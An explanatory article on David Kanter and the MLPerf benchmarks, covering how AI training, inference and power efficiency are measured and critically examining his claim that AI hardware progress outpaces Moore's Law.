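# David Kanter on AI hardware progress, compute efficiency and power measurement

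## Who is David Kanter, and what do the MLPerf benchmarks measure?

David Kanter is a semiconductor analyst and a founder of MLCommons, the non-profit industry consortium that runs the MLPerf benchmarks. MLPerf is a family of standard tests for the speed and energy efficiency of AI systems. Chip makers, server makers and cloud companies run the tests on their own machines, and MLCommons publishes the results in dated batches called rounds, usually two a year for each of the main suites. Kanter has led the project for most of its history. He argues from its results that AI systems improve much faster than Moore's Law, the historical trend of transistor density on chips doubling about every two years.

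Moore's Law describes transistor density rather than speed. To make the comparison, Kanter (2025) assumed in the conference talk *MLCommons and MLPerf* that performance rises in proportion to the number of transistors.

The tests cover training and inference. Training means using data to adjust a model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the model does a task well enough. Inference means running the finished model on new inputs, for instance to label a photo or answer a question. Both happen mostly on accelerators, chips built or adapted for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. MLPerf started with training in 2018 and added inference soon after. Later suites cover phones, tiny embedded devices, storage, personal computers and cars.

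### Kanter's career

Kanter, born in 1982, grew up in Seattle and studied mathematics and economics at the University of Chicago. According to The Forecast's *Shaping the Future of Enterprise AI with Intellectual Curiosity* (2025), he began writing around then for Real World Tech, a website of detailed analysis for computer engineers, and ended up running it after moving to Silicon Valley in 2005. He also founded a microprocessor and compiler startup, joined Aster Data Systems as an early employee, and consulted for Intel, Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Applied Materials and others, according to his biography in *Challenges and Directions in ML System Performance* (Kanter, 2021). Several of those clients sell hardware that MLPerf tests, which is ordinary for a chip analyst but relevant when weighing his views.

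Kanter led the working groups for MLPerf Inference, Mobile and Power. He was already executive director in July 2020, when Kisaco Research's *MLPerf, MLCommons, and improving benchmarking* (2020) described MLPerf becoming part of its new parent organization, MLCommons. His title changed on 26 June 2024, when Peter Mattson, a Google engineer and another leader of the project, told members that Kanter would become Head of MLPerf and report to the board, with Rebecca Weiss as interim executive director. In *MLCommons Leadership Evolution*, Kanter (2024) welcomed the chance to concentrate on MLPerf and its working groups. Some later pages still use his old title, including the one for his January 2025 talk. Kanter (2026) signs *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* as "Founder, Head of MLPerf".

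### How a training result comes about

To get a training result, a server maker uses its system to train a model chosen by MLCommons, on a set dataset, until the model reaches a set quality. The score is the wall-clock time this takes, called the time-to-train. In the long-running image test, systems trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photographs until it reached 75.9% accuracy on photographs held back from training. In a language test in version 5.0, they trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on the text collection C4 to a log perplexity of 5.6. (Log perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better.) MLCommons' official results page, *MLPerf Training*, lists these targets.

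The company's engineers then rewrite the reference code for their own hardware. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), which Kanter co-wrote, explains that this is allowed because AI chips and their software differ too much for any single program to run fairly on all of them. The engineers may also tune certain hyperparameters, which are settings such as the batch size (the number of examples the system processes between updates to the model). The list is restricted to protect firms that cannot afford a long search for the best settings.

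Submitters then time several training runs, because training is partly random. The model starts from random weights and the data arrive in random order, so two runs on the same machine can need different numbers of epochs (full passes through the dataset) to reach the target. Submitters drop the fastest and slowest times and average the rest. Mattson and colleagues asked for five runs on vision tests and ten on the others. The range has since widened. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* lists a minimum of 40 runs for a medical imaging test and three for a large language model, which leaves only one run to report after the fastest and slowest are dropped.

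MLCommons estimates that, after this averaging, results still vary by very roughly plus or minus 2.5% for imaging tests and 5% for the others. A 3% gap between two language results is therefore little evidence that one system is faster, while a doubling between rounds is far outside the noise. If a run reaches the target in fewer epochs than the reference code needs with the same settings, MLCommons corrects for luck by adjusting the time to the expected number of epochs.

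Every submitter hands in logs from all its runs, its code and a description of its system by a common deadline. Under the submission rules that MLCommons had in force in May 2024, each submitter must then review at least one other entry, and anyone who objects must cite the lines of code at issue and the rule they break. A committee that includes every submitter tries to settle objections by what the rules call "grudging consensus". If that fails, the submitters vote, with one vote per organisation, and a company may vote on its own case. MLCommons argues that this balances interests because the company's rivals sit on the same committee. During the review, a submitter may also copy a rival's hyperparameters and resubmit. MLCommons publishes all the results, code and logs together about four weeks after the deadline, but the committee's deliberations stay confidential.

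Each entry also belongs to one of two divisions. In the closed division, everyone trains a model mathematically equivalent to the reference, so differences in time come from hardware and software and vendors can compare machines directly. The open division is for demonstrating better ideas, so submitters may change the model or the training method, as long as they keep the dataset and the quality measure. A separate label shows whether the system is already available to buy or rent, will be soon, or is a prototype or internal machine.

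### Why time-to-train, and what the clock leaves out

A simpler score would be throughput, the number of training examples a system processes per second. Engineers can measure it in minutes without finishing a training run. The trouble is that throughput is only part of the time that matters:

time-to-train ≈ (epochs needed × examples per epoch) ÷ throughput

Some changes that raise throughput also raise the number of epochs needed. Kanter's 2021 slides cite lower-precision arithmetic, which uses fewer digits per number, and larger batches. Both let a system process each example faster, but the model can learn less from each pass over the data, so training may take longer overall.

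Mattson and colleagues report that in the first MLPerf round, ResNet-50 needed about 64 epochs at a batch size of roughly 4,000 images and more than 80 at 16,000, which increased the total computation by 30%. A system that gained 20% in throughput from the larger batch would therefore take about 8% longer to train the model (1.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.08). With some low-precision number formats, the model never matches the accuracy of full-precision training, and the gap may appear only after tens of epochs, long after a short throughput test would have ended.

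MLPerf took the idea of timing systems to a set accuracy from DAWNBench, an earlier Stanford competition. *Analysis of DAWNBench, a Time-to-Accuracy Machine Learning Performance Benchmark* (2018) describes the problem this method addresses. Large batches and reduced precision improve proxy measures such as time per epoch but can keep a model from reaching the same accuracy on unseen data. In his slides, Kanter calls time-to-train the "least bad choice", noting that it takes a lot of computation and varies a lot from run to run.

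The clock starts when the system first touches training or validation data and stops when the model reaches the target. It leaves out three things:

- Starting up the system, because that depends on how a particular cluster is managed and how busy it is.
- Creating and compiling the model, up to a limit of 20 minutes in the original rules.
- Converting the dataset to a convenient file format, because a company does this once and reuses the result for many runs.

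The 20-minute allowance is generous compared with the scores, since large systems finish some of the tests in minutes. Mattson and colleagues justify it by the size of the public datasets, which are much smaller than industrial ones. Twenty minutes of compilation is negligible in a real job that lasts weeks, but it could dominate a benchmark result. Excluding compilation time seems right for anyone using MLPerf to compare machines for big jobs, though it makes a published time of a few minutes shorter than the time an engineer would spend waiting. The timing also excludes the search for good hyperparameters, because it happens before the timed runs.

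Time-to-train also has to be read alongside the size of the machine. The largest systems in the November 2026 round, Training v6.1, had 10,240 GPUs (Schilling 2026, *MLPerf Training v6.1*), while other entrants submit single servers. In his slides, Kanter warns against comparing speed per chip between a system of 8 processors and one of about 4,000, because larger systems are less efficient and need bigger batches, which require more computation.

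### Inference and its four scenarios

An inference test starts with a trained model. In the closed division, all submitters use the same weights, and the model's answers must stay above a set accuracy. Submitters may quantise the model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to make it faster. They must describe a reproducible method for doing so, and they may not retrain the model to recover lost accuracy.

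A standard program, the load generator, sends queries to the system and times the replies. Reddi, Cheng, Kanter and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Inference Benchmark*, describe how it imitates different uses. To imitate one person using one device, it sends a query, waits for the answer and sends the next. To imitate a busy website, it sends queries at random intervals that follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent arrivals. Kanter's slides pair each of the four classic scenarios with an example and a score:

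| Scenario | Kanter's example | What counts as the score |
|---|---|---|
| Single stream | Augmented vision on a phone | Latency: the delay before each answer |
| Multiple stream | Driving assistance with several cameras | Number of streams handled within a delay limit |
| Server | A translation website | Queries per second within a delay limit |
| Offline | Sorting a photo collection | Throughput, with no delay limit |

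The split matters because a system can do well in one scenario and poorly in another. A machine that waits to collect a large batch of queries can do very well offline, but the delay would hurt its results in the server scenario, where each user is waiting for an answer.

Chatbots and AI agents are hard to test with this design because their answers are long and new models keep appearing. In a summary of a 2026 talk by Kanter, Tech Field Day reports a plan to test systems through the kind of standard interface that customers already use, and to publish results more often than every six months. Results for the newer MLPerf Endpoints suite, which measures AI model serving, were available in November 2026.

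### Who submits, and what they choose to enter

MLCommons named 24 submitting organisations for Training v6.0 in June 2026. They included the chip designers AMD and Nvidia, Google, server makers such as Dell, HPE and Supermicro, and cloud providers such as CoreWeave and Oracle. Many of the server makers and cloud providers submit systems built around another company's accelerators. In the previous round, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results*, 20 submitters entered 65 different systems that used only 12 kinds of accelerator.

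The same industry supports MLCommons and helps govern it. Kanter said in early 2025 that MLCommons had more than 125 members and described it as "powered by our members". Mattson's 2024 announcement mentions industry sponsors of its separate work on AI safety. The new directors MLCommons announced in 2021 came from Graphcore, Myrtle.ai, Qualcomm and Intel, which all make AI hardware or software.

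MLPerf does not require submitters to enter every benchmark. Writing for Nvidia, Koparkar (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* that the company's platform was the only one with results on every benchmark in v6.1. Google (2026) entered ten results in that round, some on its own TPUs and some on Nvidia GPUs. Mattson and colleagues point out that results may be missing for legitimate reasons, since some models cannot train at the batch sizes the largest systems need and some chips target only certain applications. They give these gaps as one reason MLPerf has no overall score.

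A less innocent reason is possible because the timetable lets a company see how it compares with its rivals before it decides which results to make public. Under the rules of May 2024, submitters receive a summary of everyone's results half an hour after the deadline, and they can withdraw some or all of their own until nearly three weeks later. MLPerf tables are thus a poor guide to the typical AI system, or to how a chip performs on the tests its maker skipped. This matters less for the comparison Kanter likes to make, which follows the best result on each test from round to round, because a company has little reason to withdraw a winning entry. Fast systems that their owners never enter are a bigger gap in that comparison.

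Kanter argues that published MLPerf results can be trusted because the methods behind them are also published and peer reviewed. In 2025 he told an audience that nobody would believe him if he said he had jumped 50 feet in the air, but that they could try it themselves if he explained that he had used a big trampoline. Vendors similarly publish their code, settings and logs, so customers can copy the method or adapt it to their own machines. Competitors, who have every motive to find faults, review this material first. MLCommons also audits results on some of the benchmarks and restricts how vendors advertise them. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* forbid vendors to compare an MLPerf result with a number produced outside MLPerf, and require them to state differences in version, division and chip count.

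These checks work well against false results. They do much less about true results that a vendor has selected from a larger set, because reviewers can object only to what was submitted. They also don't measure how capable AI models are becoming. When a listener at the same talk worried that developers train their models with the benchmark questions in mind, Kanter replied that MLPerf has a different purpose. He said it generally sets a required level of accuracy, and any system that meets it has a valid submission. He also said that "no benchmark is perfect". He compared a benchmark to a compass heading, and thought an error of five or ten degrees was acceptable as long as the whole industry travelled together and corrected its course along the way.

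## How much faster have AI systems become, and do they outpace Moore's Law?

Between the first MLPerf training round in late 2018 and the round of November 2023, the best times on the oldest tests improved by a factor of 32 to 49. Moore's Law would give a factor of about 5.7 over five years. Some of the extra gain came from better chips and software, and some from companies using far more chips. Kanter counts both as progress, but measuring how much more AI a fixed amount of hardware can train requires separating them.

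### Kanter's claims from 2021 to 2025

Kanter reported in his September 2021 slides that the best training results had improved 6.8- to 11-fold since the first round. BINUS University's *AI Training Is Outpacing Moore's Law*, a repost of an IEEE Spectrum article, attributes little more than a doubling over the same period to denser transistors and quotes Kanter as saying that the gains "managed to dramatically outstrip Moore's Law". Eponymous Pickle's *We are Training Much Faster Now* (2022), which copies a later IEEE Spectrum report, reports that training was nearly twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of software and system design.

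In June 2023, Kanter told a press briefing that performance had risen "30 to 50X" since 2018 and that this was "about 10X faster than Moore's Law", VentureBeat reported. That November, in *Congratulations to MLPerf Training and HPC on new benchmarks and results!*, Kanter (2023) told MLCommons members that the five-year gain was 32- to 49-fold. He also reported that the best result on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters that MLPerf had added as a test in June, had improved 2.8-fold in five months.

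Kanter told reporters he didn't know whether that pace would continue (VentureBeat, 2023). It did not continue in the next round, in June 2024, when GPT-3 training was up to 1.2 times faster and the test based on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was 1.8 times faster (VentureBeat, 2024).

In his January 2025 talk, Kanter said that performance on AI training tests was sometimes up to 10 times ahead of Moore's Law and had in some cases improved 50-fold. He showed a chart of performance over time on a logarithmic scale, with one line for each test and a line for Moore's Law along the bottom. He stressed that the chart compares the best submission on each test in every round, so he had not picked a weak starting point.

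### What "10X faster than Moore's Law" means

A 49-fold gain is about 5.6 doublings, since 2^5.6 ≈ 49. Spread over 60 months, that is one doubling every 10.7 months. Moore's Law allows 2.5 doublings in the same time, or 2^2.5 ≈ 5.7-fold. The same calculation for Kanter's three dated claims gives:

| Claim | Gain | Approximate period | Moore's Law gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 6.8 to 11-fold | 2.5 years, to June 2021 | 2.4-fold | 9 to 11 months |
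| June 2023 | 30 to 50-fold | 4.5 years | 4.8-fold | 10 to 11 months |
| November 2023 | 32 to 49-fold | 5 years | 5.7-fold | 11 to 12 months |

The "10X faster" figure compares total gains, not rates of improvement, and it describes the top of the range. A 50-fold gain is about 10 times the 4.8-fold gain Moore's Law predicts, while a 30-fold gain is about 6 times. Even on the test that improved most, performance doubled only about 2.2 times as often as Moore's Law predicts (every 10.7 months instead of every 24).

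The distinction matters because the ratio of total gains keeps growing even if neither trend speeds up. At the same two rates, ten years would produce gains of about 2,400-fold and 32-fold, and Kanter could then say AI systems were 75 times ahead. His January 2025 figures are also hard to reconcile without dates. Moore's Law gives about an eightfold gain over the six years since the first round, so a 50-fold gain over that period would be a sixfold lead rather than a tenfold one.

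Averaging over a long period also obscures years of slow progress. At the June 2023 briefing, Kanter said that results had improved by between 5% and 54% over the previous year. Moore's Law works out at 41% a year, so the slowest tests were improving at well below that rate when he made the "10X" comparison. The 1.2-fold gain on GPT-3 between November 2023 and June 2024 was roughly what Moore's Law predicts for seven months.

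### Where the gains come from

In 2023, Kanter listed better silicon, more efficient algorithms, better compilers and bigger systems with faster connections among the causes of the speedup. Companies usually change several of these at once, but a few comparisons come close to isolating the effect of one.

Kanter noted that the most advanced chips used a 16-nanometre manufacturing process when MLPerf began and a 5-nanometre process by 2023. In *Hopper Leads MLPerf Training Scores*, Byrne compared Nvidia's H100 with its predecessor, the A100, using MLPerf results from November 2022. The H100 was on average twice as fast on seven tests and only slightly faster on the eighth, which trains a program to play Go.

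Lower-precision number formats are partly a chip improvement and partly a software one. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates, from limited data, that 16-bit numbers on specialised circuits are roughly 10 times as fast as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Vendors have since moved to 8 and then 4 bits. Intel said in November 2023 that its Gaudi 2 chip had become 103% faster since June, partly by using an 8-bit format.

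Two years later, Nvidia used a 4-bit format in all its language-model entries. Its Blackwell chips can do twice as many 4-bit operations per clock cycle as 8-bit ones. The engineers switched back to 8 bits for the last few training iterations to protect accuracy. Kanter had described this kind of gradual adoption in his January talk. He said a vendor first gets a new format to work in some places, and six months or a year later its software is good enough to use the format everywhere.

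Software alone can also make systems faster. In his 2021 slides, Kanter compares single machines with identical hardware across the first three MLPerf rounds and finds speedups of up to 2.1 times. This probably understates the gains on some tests, because MLPerf raised their accuracy targets between rounds. Lambda, a cloud company, cut its time on one test from 14.25 to 11.59 minutes between the November 2025 and June 2026 rounds, and attributes the whole difference to software. Nvidia's David Salvator told reporters in 2024 that software typically makes a given chip design 2 to 2.5 times faster over its life.

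Many of these software gains are small on their own. Kanter said in 2025 that sorting the training data cleverly can sometimes add 20% or 30%. For the 2023 round, Nvidia reordered the text examples in its largest entry for BERT, an older language model, so that every GPU had a similar amount of work at each step. This added 6%. Removing delays caused by ordinary processors helped make a test of recommendation software 57% faster on the same 128 GPUs.

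A rough calculation suggests that chips and software could outpace Moore's Law without larger clusters. If a new generation of chips doubles performance every two years or so, and software doubles it again over the same period, performance rises fourfold, compared with twofold under Moore's Law. This estimate is somewhat generous, because 2.1-fold was the best software result in Kanter's comparison and Salvator was describing his own company's products.

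Larger clusters have also cut training time sharply. In Kanter's 2021 slides, the largest systems used 4 to 64 times as many processors as the largest systems of less than two years earlier. In the round after June 2021, tests that took Microsoft's largest systems, with up to 2,048 GPUs, less than a minute often took the company 20 minutes or more with 8 GPUs.

### The objection that later entries use more chips

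A listener at Kanter's January 2025 talk said that some of the results on his chart came from 5 GPUs and others from 2,000. Kanter agreed that the systems had grown, but said that customers use larger systems to solve bigger problems and that it was "absolutely fair" to measure this.

He also argued that such growth is an achievement because MLPerf Training tests strong scaling, which means using more machines to finish a task of fixed size sooner. Many other benchmarks enlarge the dataset along with the machine, so each chip has as much work as before. MLPerf keeps the dataset the same, so as a company adds chips, each does less work between exchanges of results, and communication takes up a larger share of the time.

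The results support him on the difficulty. When Nvidia's engineers first spread a protein-folding model over four times as many GPUs with one technique, it ran only 1.7 times as fast, and going to eight times as many brought no further gain. In MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave gives its times for DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters:

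- 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs
- 3.09 minutes on 4,096 GPUs
- 2.02 minutes on 8,192 GPUs

The first doubling of the cluster made training 1.8 times as fast, and the second only 1.5 times. Accelerator-time, the number of accelerators multiplied by the time they run, rose by 46% from the smallest of these systems to the largest. Systems with Nvidia's slightly older GB200 chips gained less from doubling. Their time on the same test fell from 4.38 minutes with 4,096 GPUs to 3.34 minutes with 8,192, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Sweeps Every MLPerf 6.0 Benchmark With No Competition In Sight* (2026).

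But the objection still counts against the comparison with Moore's Law. If performance rises in proportion to transistors, as Kanter assumes, a company that buys three times as many of the same chips should get three times the performance without any technical progress. The Moore's Law line is therefore a sensible baseline for a fixed number of chips but too low for a growing cluster.

Nearly all of the 2.8-fold jump in GPT-3 training speed in 2023 came from extra hardware. Nvidia set the new record of 3.92 minutes with 10,752 H100 GPUs, three times as many as in the largest entry of the previous round, so accelerator-time rose by about 7% (3 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 1.07). On clusters of the same size as before (512 and 768 GPUs), Nvidia reports that software made training about 10% faster. MLCommons (2023) announced the speedup and the record system of over 10,000 accelerators in the same press release,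 without connecting them. The release quotes Kanter calling it "exciting to see 2.8X better performance in mere months".

RetinaNet, an object-detection test, is a more extreme example from the same round. Nvidia went from 768 to 2,048 GPUs and improved its speed by 64%, so accelerator-time also rose by more than 60%.

### Results with the number of chips held fixed

MLCommons has sometimes published a fairer comparison, between systems of the same size. For Training v5.0 in June 2025, MLCommons (2025) compared systems with 8 processors. The Stable Diffusion test had become 2.28 times faster in six months, and a test of fine-tuning (adapting an already trained language model) 2.10 times faster. Moore's Law would give a 1.19-fold gain over the same period. Larger clusters don't explain these gains, so they are better evidence for Kanter's view than the 49-fold figure. However, Nvidia's Blackwell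 chips had become available between the two rounds, and such a jump won't recur every six months.

Results on older tests improved less. On systems with 64 processors, RetinaNet became 1.43 times faster between November 2023 and June 2025, while Moore's Law would give about 1.73 times. MLCommons takes the difference between old and new tests as a sign that the industry is prioritising newer kinds of AI. That seems right, and it means progress on a test depends partly on how many engineers are still working on it. Results on a new test may also improve quickly at first because nobody has tuned their software for it yet.

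### The record from November 2025 to November 2026

The speedups in Training v5.1, in November 2025, came from both larger clusters and better performance per GPU. By Nvidia's account, the best time for Llama 3.1 405B improved 2.7-fold to 10 minutes, while the number of GPUs rose from 2,496 to 5,120. The extra GPUs account for a factor of 2.05, and better performance per GPU accounts for the remaining factor of 1.3. At nearly equal cluster sizes, the gain per GPU was larger: 42% in five months, compared with about 16% under Moore's Law.

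The next round, v6.0 in June 2026, looks different. Nvidia GPUs had the fastest times on every test in both rounds, so the best results on the five tests common to both can be worked out from its 2025 and 2026 tables:

| Test | Best in v5.1 | Best in v6.0 | Change in time | Change in accelerator-time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 min on 5,120 GPUs | 7.07 min on 8,192 | −29% | +13% |
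| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.2 min on 512 | 4.46 min on 1,024 | −14% | +72% |
| Llama 2 70B (fine-tuning) | 0.40 min on 512 | 0.4 min on 512 | none | none |
| FLUX.1 (image generation) | 12.5 min on 1,152 | 17.1 min on 512 | +37% | −39% |
| DLRM-DCNv2 (recommendations) | 0.71 min on 64 | 0.67 min on 64 | −6% | −6% |

Moore's Law implies that training time should fall by about 18% in seven months. Only the time for Llama 3.1 405B fell by more than that. Microsoft set that record, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest*, but needed 60% more GPUs than the previous record holder. A chart like Kanter's would show this as another improvement faster than Moore's Law, even though the run used more accelerator-time than the one it beat.

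FLUX.1's best time, by contrast, got worse because nobody entered as large a system as before, even though the smaller system used its hardware more efficiently. The best FLUX.1 time also came from a newer version of Blackwell than before, and the best Llama 3.1 8B time from an older one. The trend in best times therefore depends partly on how many chips companies enter and which kind.

Over the year from v5.0 to v6.0, the best training time for Llama 3.1 405B fell from about 27 minutes to 7, a 3.8-fold improvement. The number of GPUs grew 3.3-fold, so accelerator-time fell by only about 14%. If performance per chip had followed Moore's Law and the larger cluster had lost no efficiency, accelerator-time would have fallen by 29%. Much of the gain from better formats and software offset the efficiency lost in running such a large cluster. A company that cared more about cost than speed could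 have kept more of that gain by using fewer GPUs.

The 10,240-GPU systems in Training v6.1, in November 2026, came from Nvidia and Microsoft. The round was the first to include Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. NVIDIA (2026) reports that Vera Rubin is 1.4 to 2 times as fast, depending on the test, as the same number of GPUs in GB300, the newest Blackwell system. The largest gain was on DeepSeek-V3, where 1,024 GPUs took 4.14 minutes instead of 8.03. GB300 had made its MLPerf debut a year earlier, and Moore's Law gives a 1.4-fold gain over a year. By Nvidia's own comparison, the new chips therefore match or beat Moore's Law on every test, but their gains are much less than tenfold.

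Vera Rubin also scaled well over the range Nvidia tested. Koparkar reports about 97% efficiency on DeepSeek-V3 when the cluster grew from 256 to 1,024 GPUs. CoreWeave's earlier results suggest that scaling gets harder beyond that range, since its efficiency dropped most between 4,096 and 8,192 GPUs.

Nobody can extend the 49-fold series to the present, because MLPerf has retired all the models from its first round. MLPerf had also dropped Llama 3.1 405B by v6.1. Each new test starts a new series, so an overall trend has to be pieced together from short ones.

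### Inference

Kanter's comparisons with Moore's Law are about training, and inference results are harder to turn into a long trend. The latest round, Inference v6.1 in September 2026, included the first Vera Rubin results, and AMD scaled up to 512 of its MI355X accelerators (Schilling, 2026, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*).

The MLPerf Endpoints results for AI model serving show a much larger difference between chip generations. Koparkar reports that on Kimi K3, a large open model built for AI agents, a Vera Rubin system with 32 GPUs produced about 41,400 tokens (pieces of text) per second, while a GB300 system with 48 GPUs produced 2,200. The Vera Rubin system therefore produced 28 times as many tokens per GPU, with both systems delivering at least 50 tokens per second to each user.

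The comparison between Vera Rubin and GB300 is weak evidence about the pace of hardware progress. The Vera Rubin result was provisional when Nvidia published it, and the GB300 system handled only 48 requests at once, compared with 1,024 for Vera Rubin. The GB300 system also responded somewhat faster than the comparison required, so it could perhaps have served more users at the minimum speed. Because the test was new, the low baseline may reflect immature software as much as an older chip.

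Even a comparison per GPU doesn't hold everything fixed, because the amount of hardware in a GPU varies. Nvidia attributes GB300's training advantage over GB200 to more memory and a larger power budget. In the Kimi K3 comparison, the Vera Rubin system drew about 2.5 times as much power per GPU as the GB300 system.

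## How is the energy use of AI systems measured, and what has been found?

A chip maker can make an AI system faster by letting each chip draw more power, so a faster system is not necessarily more efficient. MLPerf Power, the energy part of MLPerf, adds power readings to the existing speed tests, so buyers can also compare how much work each system does per unit of energy.

In his January 2025 talk, Kanter responded to a listener who had urged the industry to also measure AI's impact on people and the environment. Kanter agreed that anyone deploying a new technology should look at its broader impact, and offered MLPerf Power as the standard way to measure energy efficiency. He said he had helped start and lead MLPerf Power and had spent many years on it. Energy efficiency is only part of what the listener wanted measured. Estimating a system's carbon footprint, for example, also requires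 knowing how its electricity was generated (MLCommons, 2025).

MLCommons began measuring power with inference, publishing 862 power results alongside 1,994 speed results for Inference v1.0 in April 2021. According to AnandTech's *MLPerf Inference v1.0*, most of the power results came from one submitter, Krai. MLCommons later extended the method to tiny embedded devices and then, in 2024, to training. SMC, a cloud company that cools its servers by immersing them in liquid, describes its 2024 entries as the first certified measurements of training power.

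### Why rated power and chip readings are not enough

*MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Raghunath Rajan and colleagues, 2024), which Kanter co-wrote, rejects the simplest way to estimate energy use, which is to multiply a chip's thermal design power by its running time. Thermal design power is the amount of heat the chip's cooling system must be able to remove. It is a design limit, and real workloads often draw far less. Power supply ratings are also poor estimates because they include a margin for spikes and redundancy. Ratings also don't reflect energy saved through software, because a chip's rating stays the same however well it is programmed.

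Measuring only the accelerators' power is more realistic but still incomplete. During training, accelerators do the arithmetic, ordinary processors load the data and network equipment carries results between machines, all at different times. A company could make its accelerators look more efficient by moving work to other parts of the system. MLPerf Power therefore measures the power of the whole system as far as it can.

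Data-centre operators often quote power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a site uses divided by the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, cooling and other overheads add 20% to the energy the computers use. But an efficiently cooled site can have an excellent PUE even if its servers waste energy, and MLCommons has no practical way to check the figures that submitters would claim for their sites.

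Even accurate power readings can't show which of two machines is more efficient unless the work they do is also measured. A machine that draws half as much power as another but takes three times as long uses 50% more energy for the same job.

### How MLPerf Power takes its measurements

For most inference systems, the submitter connects the machine to a power analyser approved by SPEC, an older benchmarking organisation. A second computer synchronises its clock with the machine under test, starts the load generator and records the analyser's readings. The submitter uses an initial run to find the highest current and voltage, then sets the analyser's range to suit them for later runs. Timestamps in the performance log show which power readings belong to the test.

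The measurement must last at least 60 seconds. Submitters repeat a shorter workload until they reach that minimum and measure a longer one until it finishes, so a momentary dip or spike has little effect on the average. The main score is:

samples per joule = samples per second ÷ watts

Dividing queries per second by watts gives queries per joule, because a watt is one joule per second. In an example from AnandTech, a system answers 1,777.9 queries per second while drawing 598 watts, or about 3 queries per joule.

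Tiny devices need a different test setup, because even the signal wires from a test computer could supply some of their power. Engineers isolate the device electrically, and the device signals the start and end of the work through one of its pins. To find the energy per inference, they divide the total energy used during that period by the number of inferences. MLPerf Power does not yet cover smartphones, because their batteries, radios and overheating protection make a fair test difficult.

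Training clusters can contain thousands of servers, too many to connect to separate analysers. Submitters instead use the power sensors built into their equipment, and must document how accurate these are. If they cannot read each server separately, they may measure at the unit that distributes power to a group of servers, provided that every server in the group is working on the job. They may estimate the power of network switches if they explain the method. Software then calculates:

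energy-to-train = Σ ∫ P(t) dt

P(t) is the power of one server or switch at time t. The integral covers the timed training run, and the sum covers all the servers and switches. A server that draws a steady 7 kilowatts for half an hour adds 3.5 kilowatt-hours, or 12.6 million joules, to the total.

The training figures are therefore less uniform than the inference figures. One submitter may measure the power use of its switches while another estimates it, and sensors differ in accuracy. Kanter likewise said in his talk that MLPerf prefers a power meter for smaller systems and accepts some estimates for the largest ones.

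### What the results show

Tschand and colleagues analysed 1,841 results from 60 systems. Most of the results were for inference: 590 came from data-centre inference, 792 from edge inference (on devices and servers outside data centres), 447 from tiny devices and only 12 from training.

The paper's most striking figure is a gain of more than 100-fold in samples per joule on two language-model tests, GPT-J and Llama 2 70B, in about a year. The paper attributes this to intense commercial interest and high-impact optimisations. Weak early entries probably account for much of the gain too, since none of the improvements the paper examines separately comes close to 100-fold. A change of unit during this period, from samples per second to tokens per second, could also have affected the GPT-J figure, because the paper describes a conversion only for a different comparison. The change can't explain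 the gain on Llama 2, which MLPerf reported in tokens from the start.

Efficiency improved more slowly on older tests. On edge systems, the older language model BERT and a speech-recognition model became up to four times as efficient, while ResNet levelled off at about 1.5 times. Tiny devices made early gains of 79-fold to more than 1,000-fold, depending on the test. Efficiency then plateaued on both edge and tiny systems over the last three versions the paper covers.

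To isolate the effect of software, the paper compares systems with identical hardware across successive MLPerf versions. Energy efficiency improved in 89% of these comparisons, and by more than 50% in 18% of them. One edge system became 28% more efficient at running ResNet over four versions while its speed fell by less than 1%, so speed results alone would have missed the improvement.

Lower-precision arithmetic saves energy because the system processes and moves fewer bits. MLPerf had two versions of its BERT test, which required 99% and 99.9% of the original model's accuracy. Systems could pass the easier version with 8-bit integers but at first needed 16-bit numbers for the harder one, which made them about half as efficient. When new chips supported an 8-bit floating-point format, efficiency on the harder test rose to about 85% of that on the easier one.

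The evidence on hardware is weaker. In one case study, successive versions of a chip ran BERT with the same software, and the newest was about four times as energy-efficient as the first. The paper marks these results as unverified by MLPerf Power and uses them only to show a general trend. Its introduction puts the chip's speedup at around 1.5 times, but the case study puts it at 1.72 times. With either figure, most of the efficiency gain came from power falling to 38% of its original level.

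These gains apply to fixed tasks, and newer models can need far more energy per task. The paper reports that ResNet uses 0.0087 joules to classify an image, while Llama 2 70B uses 111.4 joules to produce an answer, nearly 13,000 times as much. A 10-watt light bulb uses 111 joules in about 11 seconds. At the paper's estimate of 292 tokens per answer, Llama 2 70B uses about 0.4 joules per token.

### The energy cost of finishing sooner

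If a cluster scaled perfectly, doubling its size would halve the training time and leave the energy used for training unchanged. In the paper's test of fine-tuning Llama 2 70B, using 64 times as many accelerators cut training time by 93% but increased the energy used 3.8-fold.

Accelerator-time therefore rose about 4.5-fold (64 × 0.07 ≈ 4.5), more than the energy did. Average power per accelerator must have fallen by roughly 15%, presumably because chips draw less power while waiting for data from one another. In this case, accelerator-time, the measure used above to compare training records, would have overstated the extra energy.

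Firmus' *MLPerf Training V4.0* gives verified figures for two systems on the same test in the same round. The last three rows of the table follow from its times and energy totals:

| | 8 GPUs | 64 GPUs | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 29.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes | −81% |
| Energy-to-train | 12.1 million joules | 20.6 million joules | +70% |
| Accelerator-time | 233 GPU-minutes | 346 GPU-minutes | +49% |
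| Average system power per GPU | 868 watts | 995 watts | +15% |
| Energy in kilowatt-hours | 3.4 | 5.7 | +70% |

Power per GPU went up in this comparison. The single 8-GPU server needed no network to other servers, which probably explains part of the difference. Energy estimates based on accelerator-time can therefore be too high or too low.

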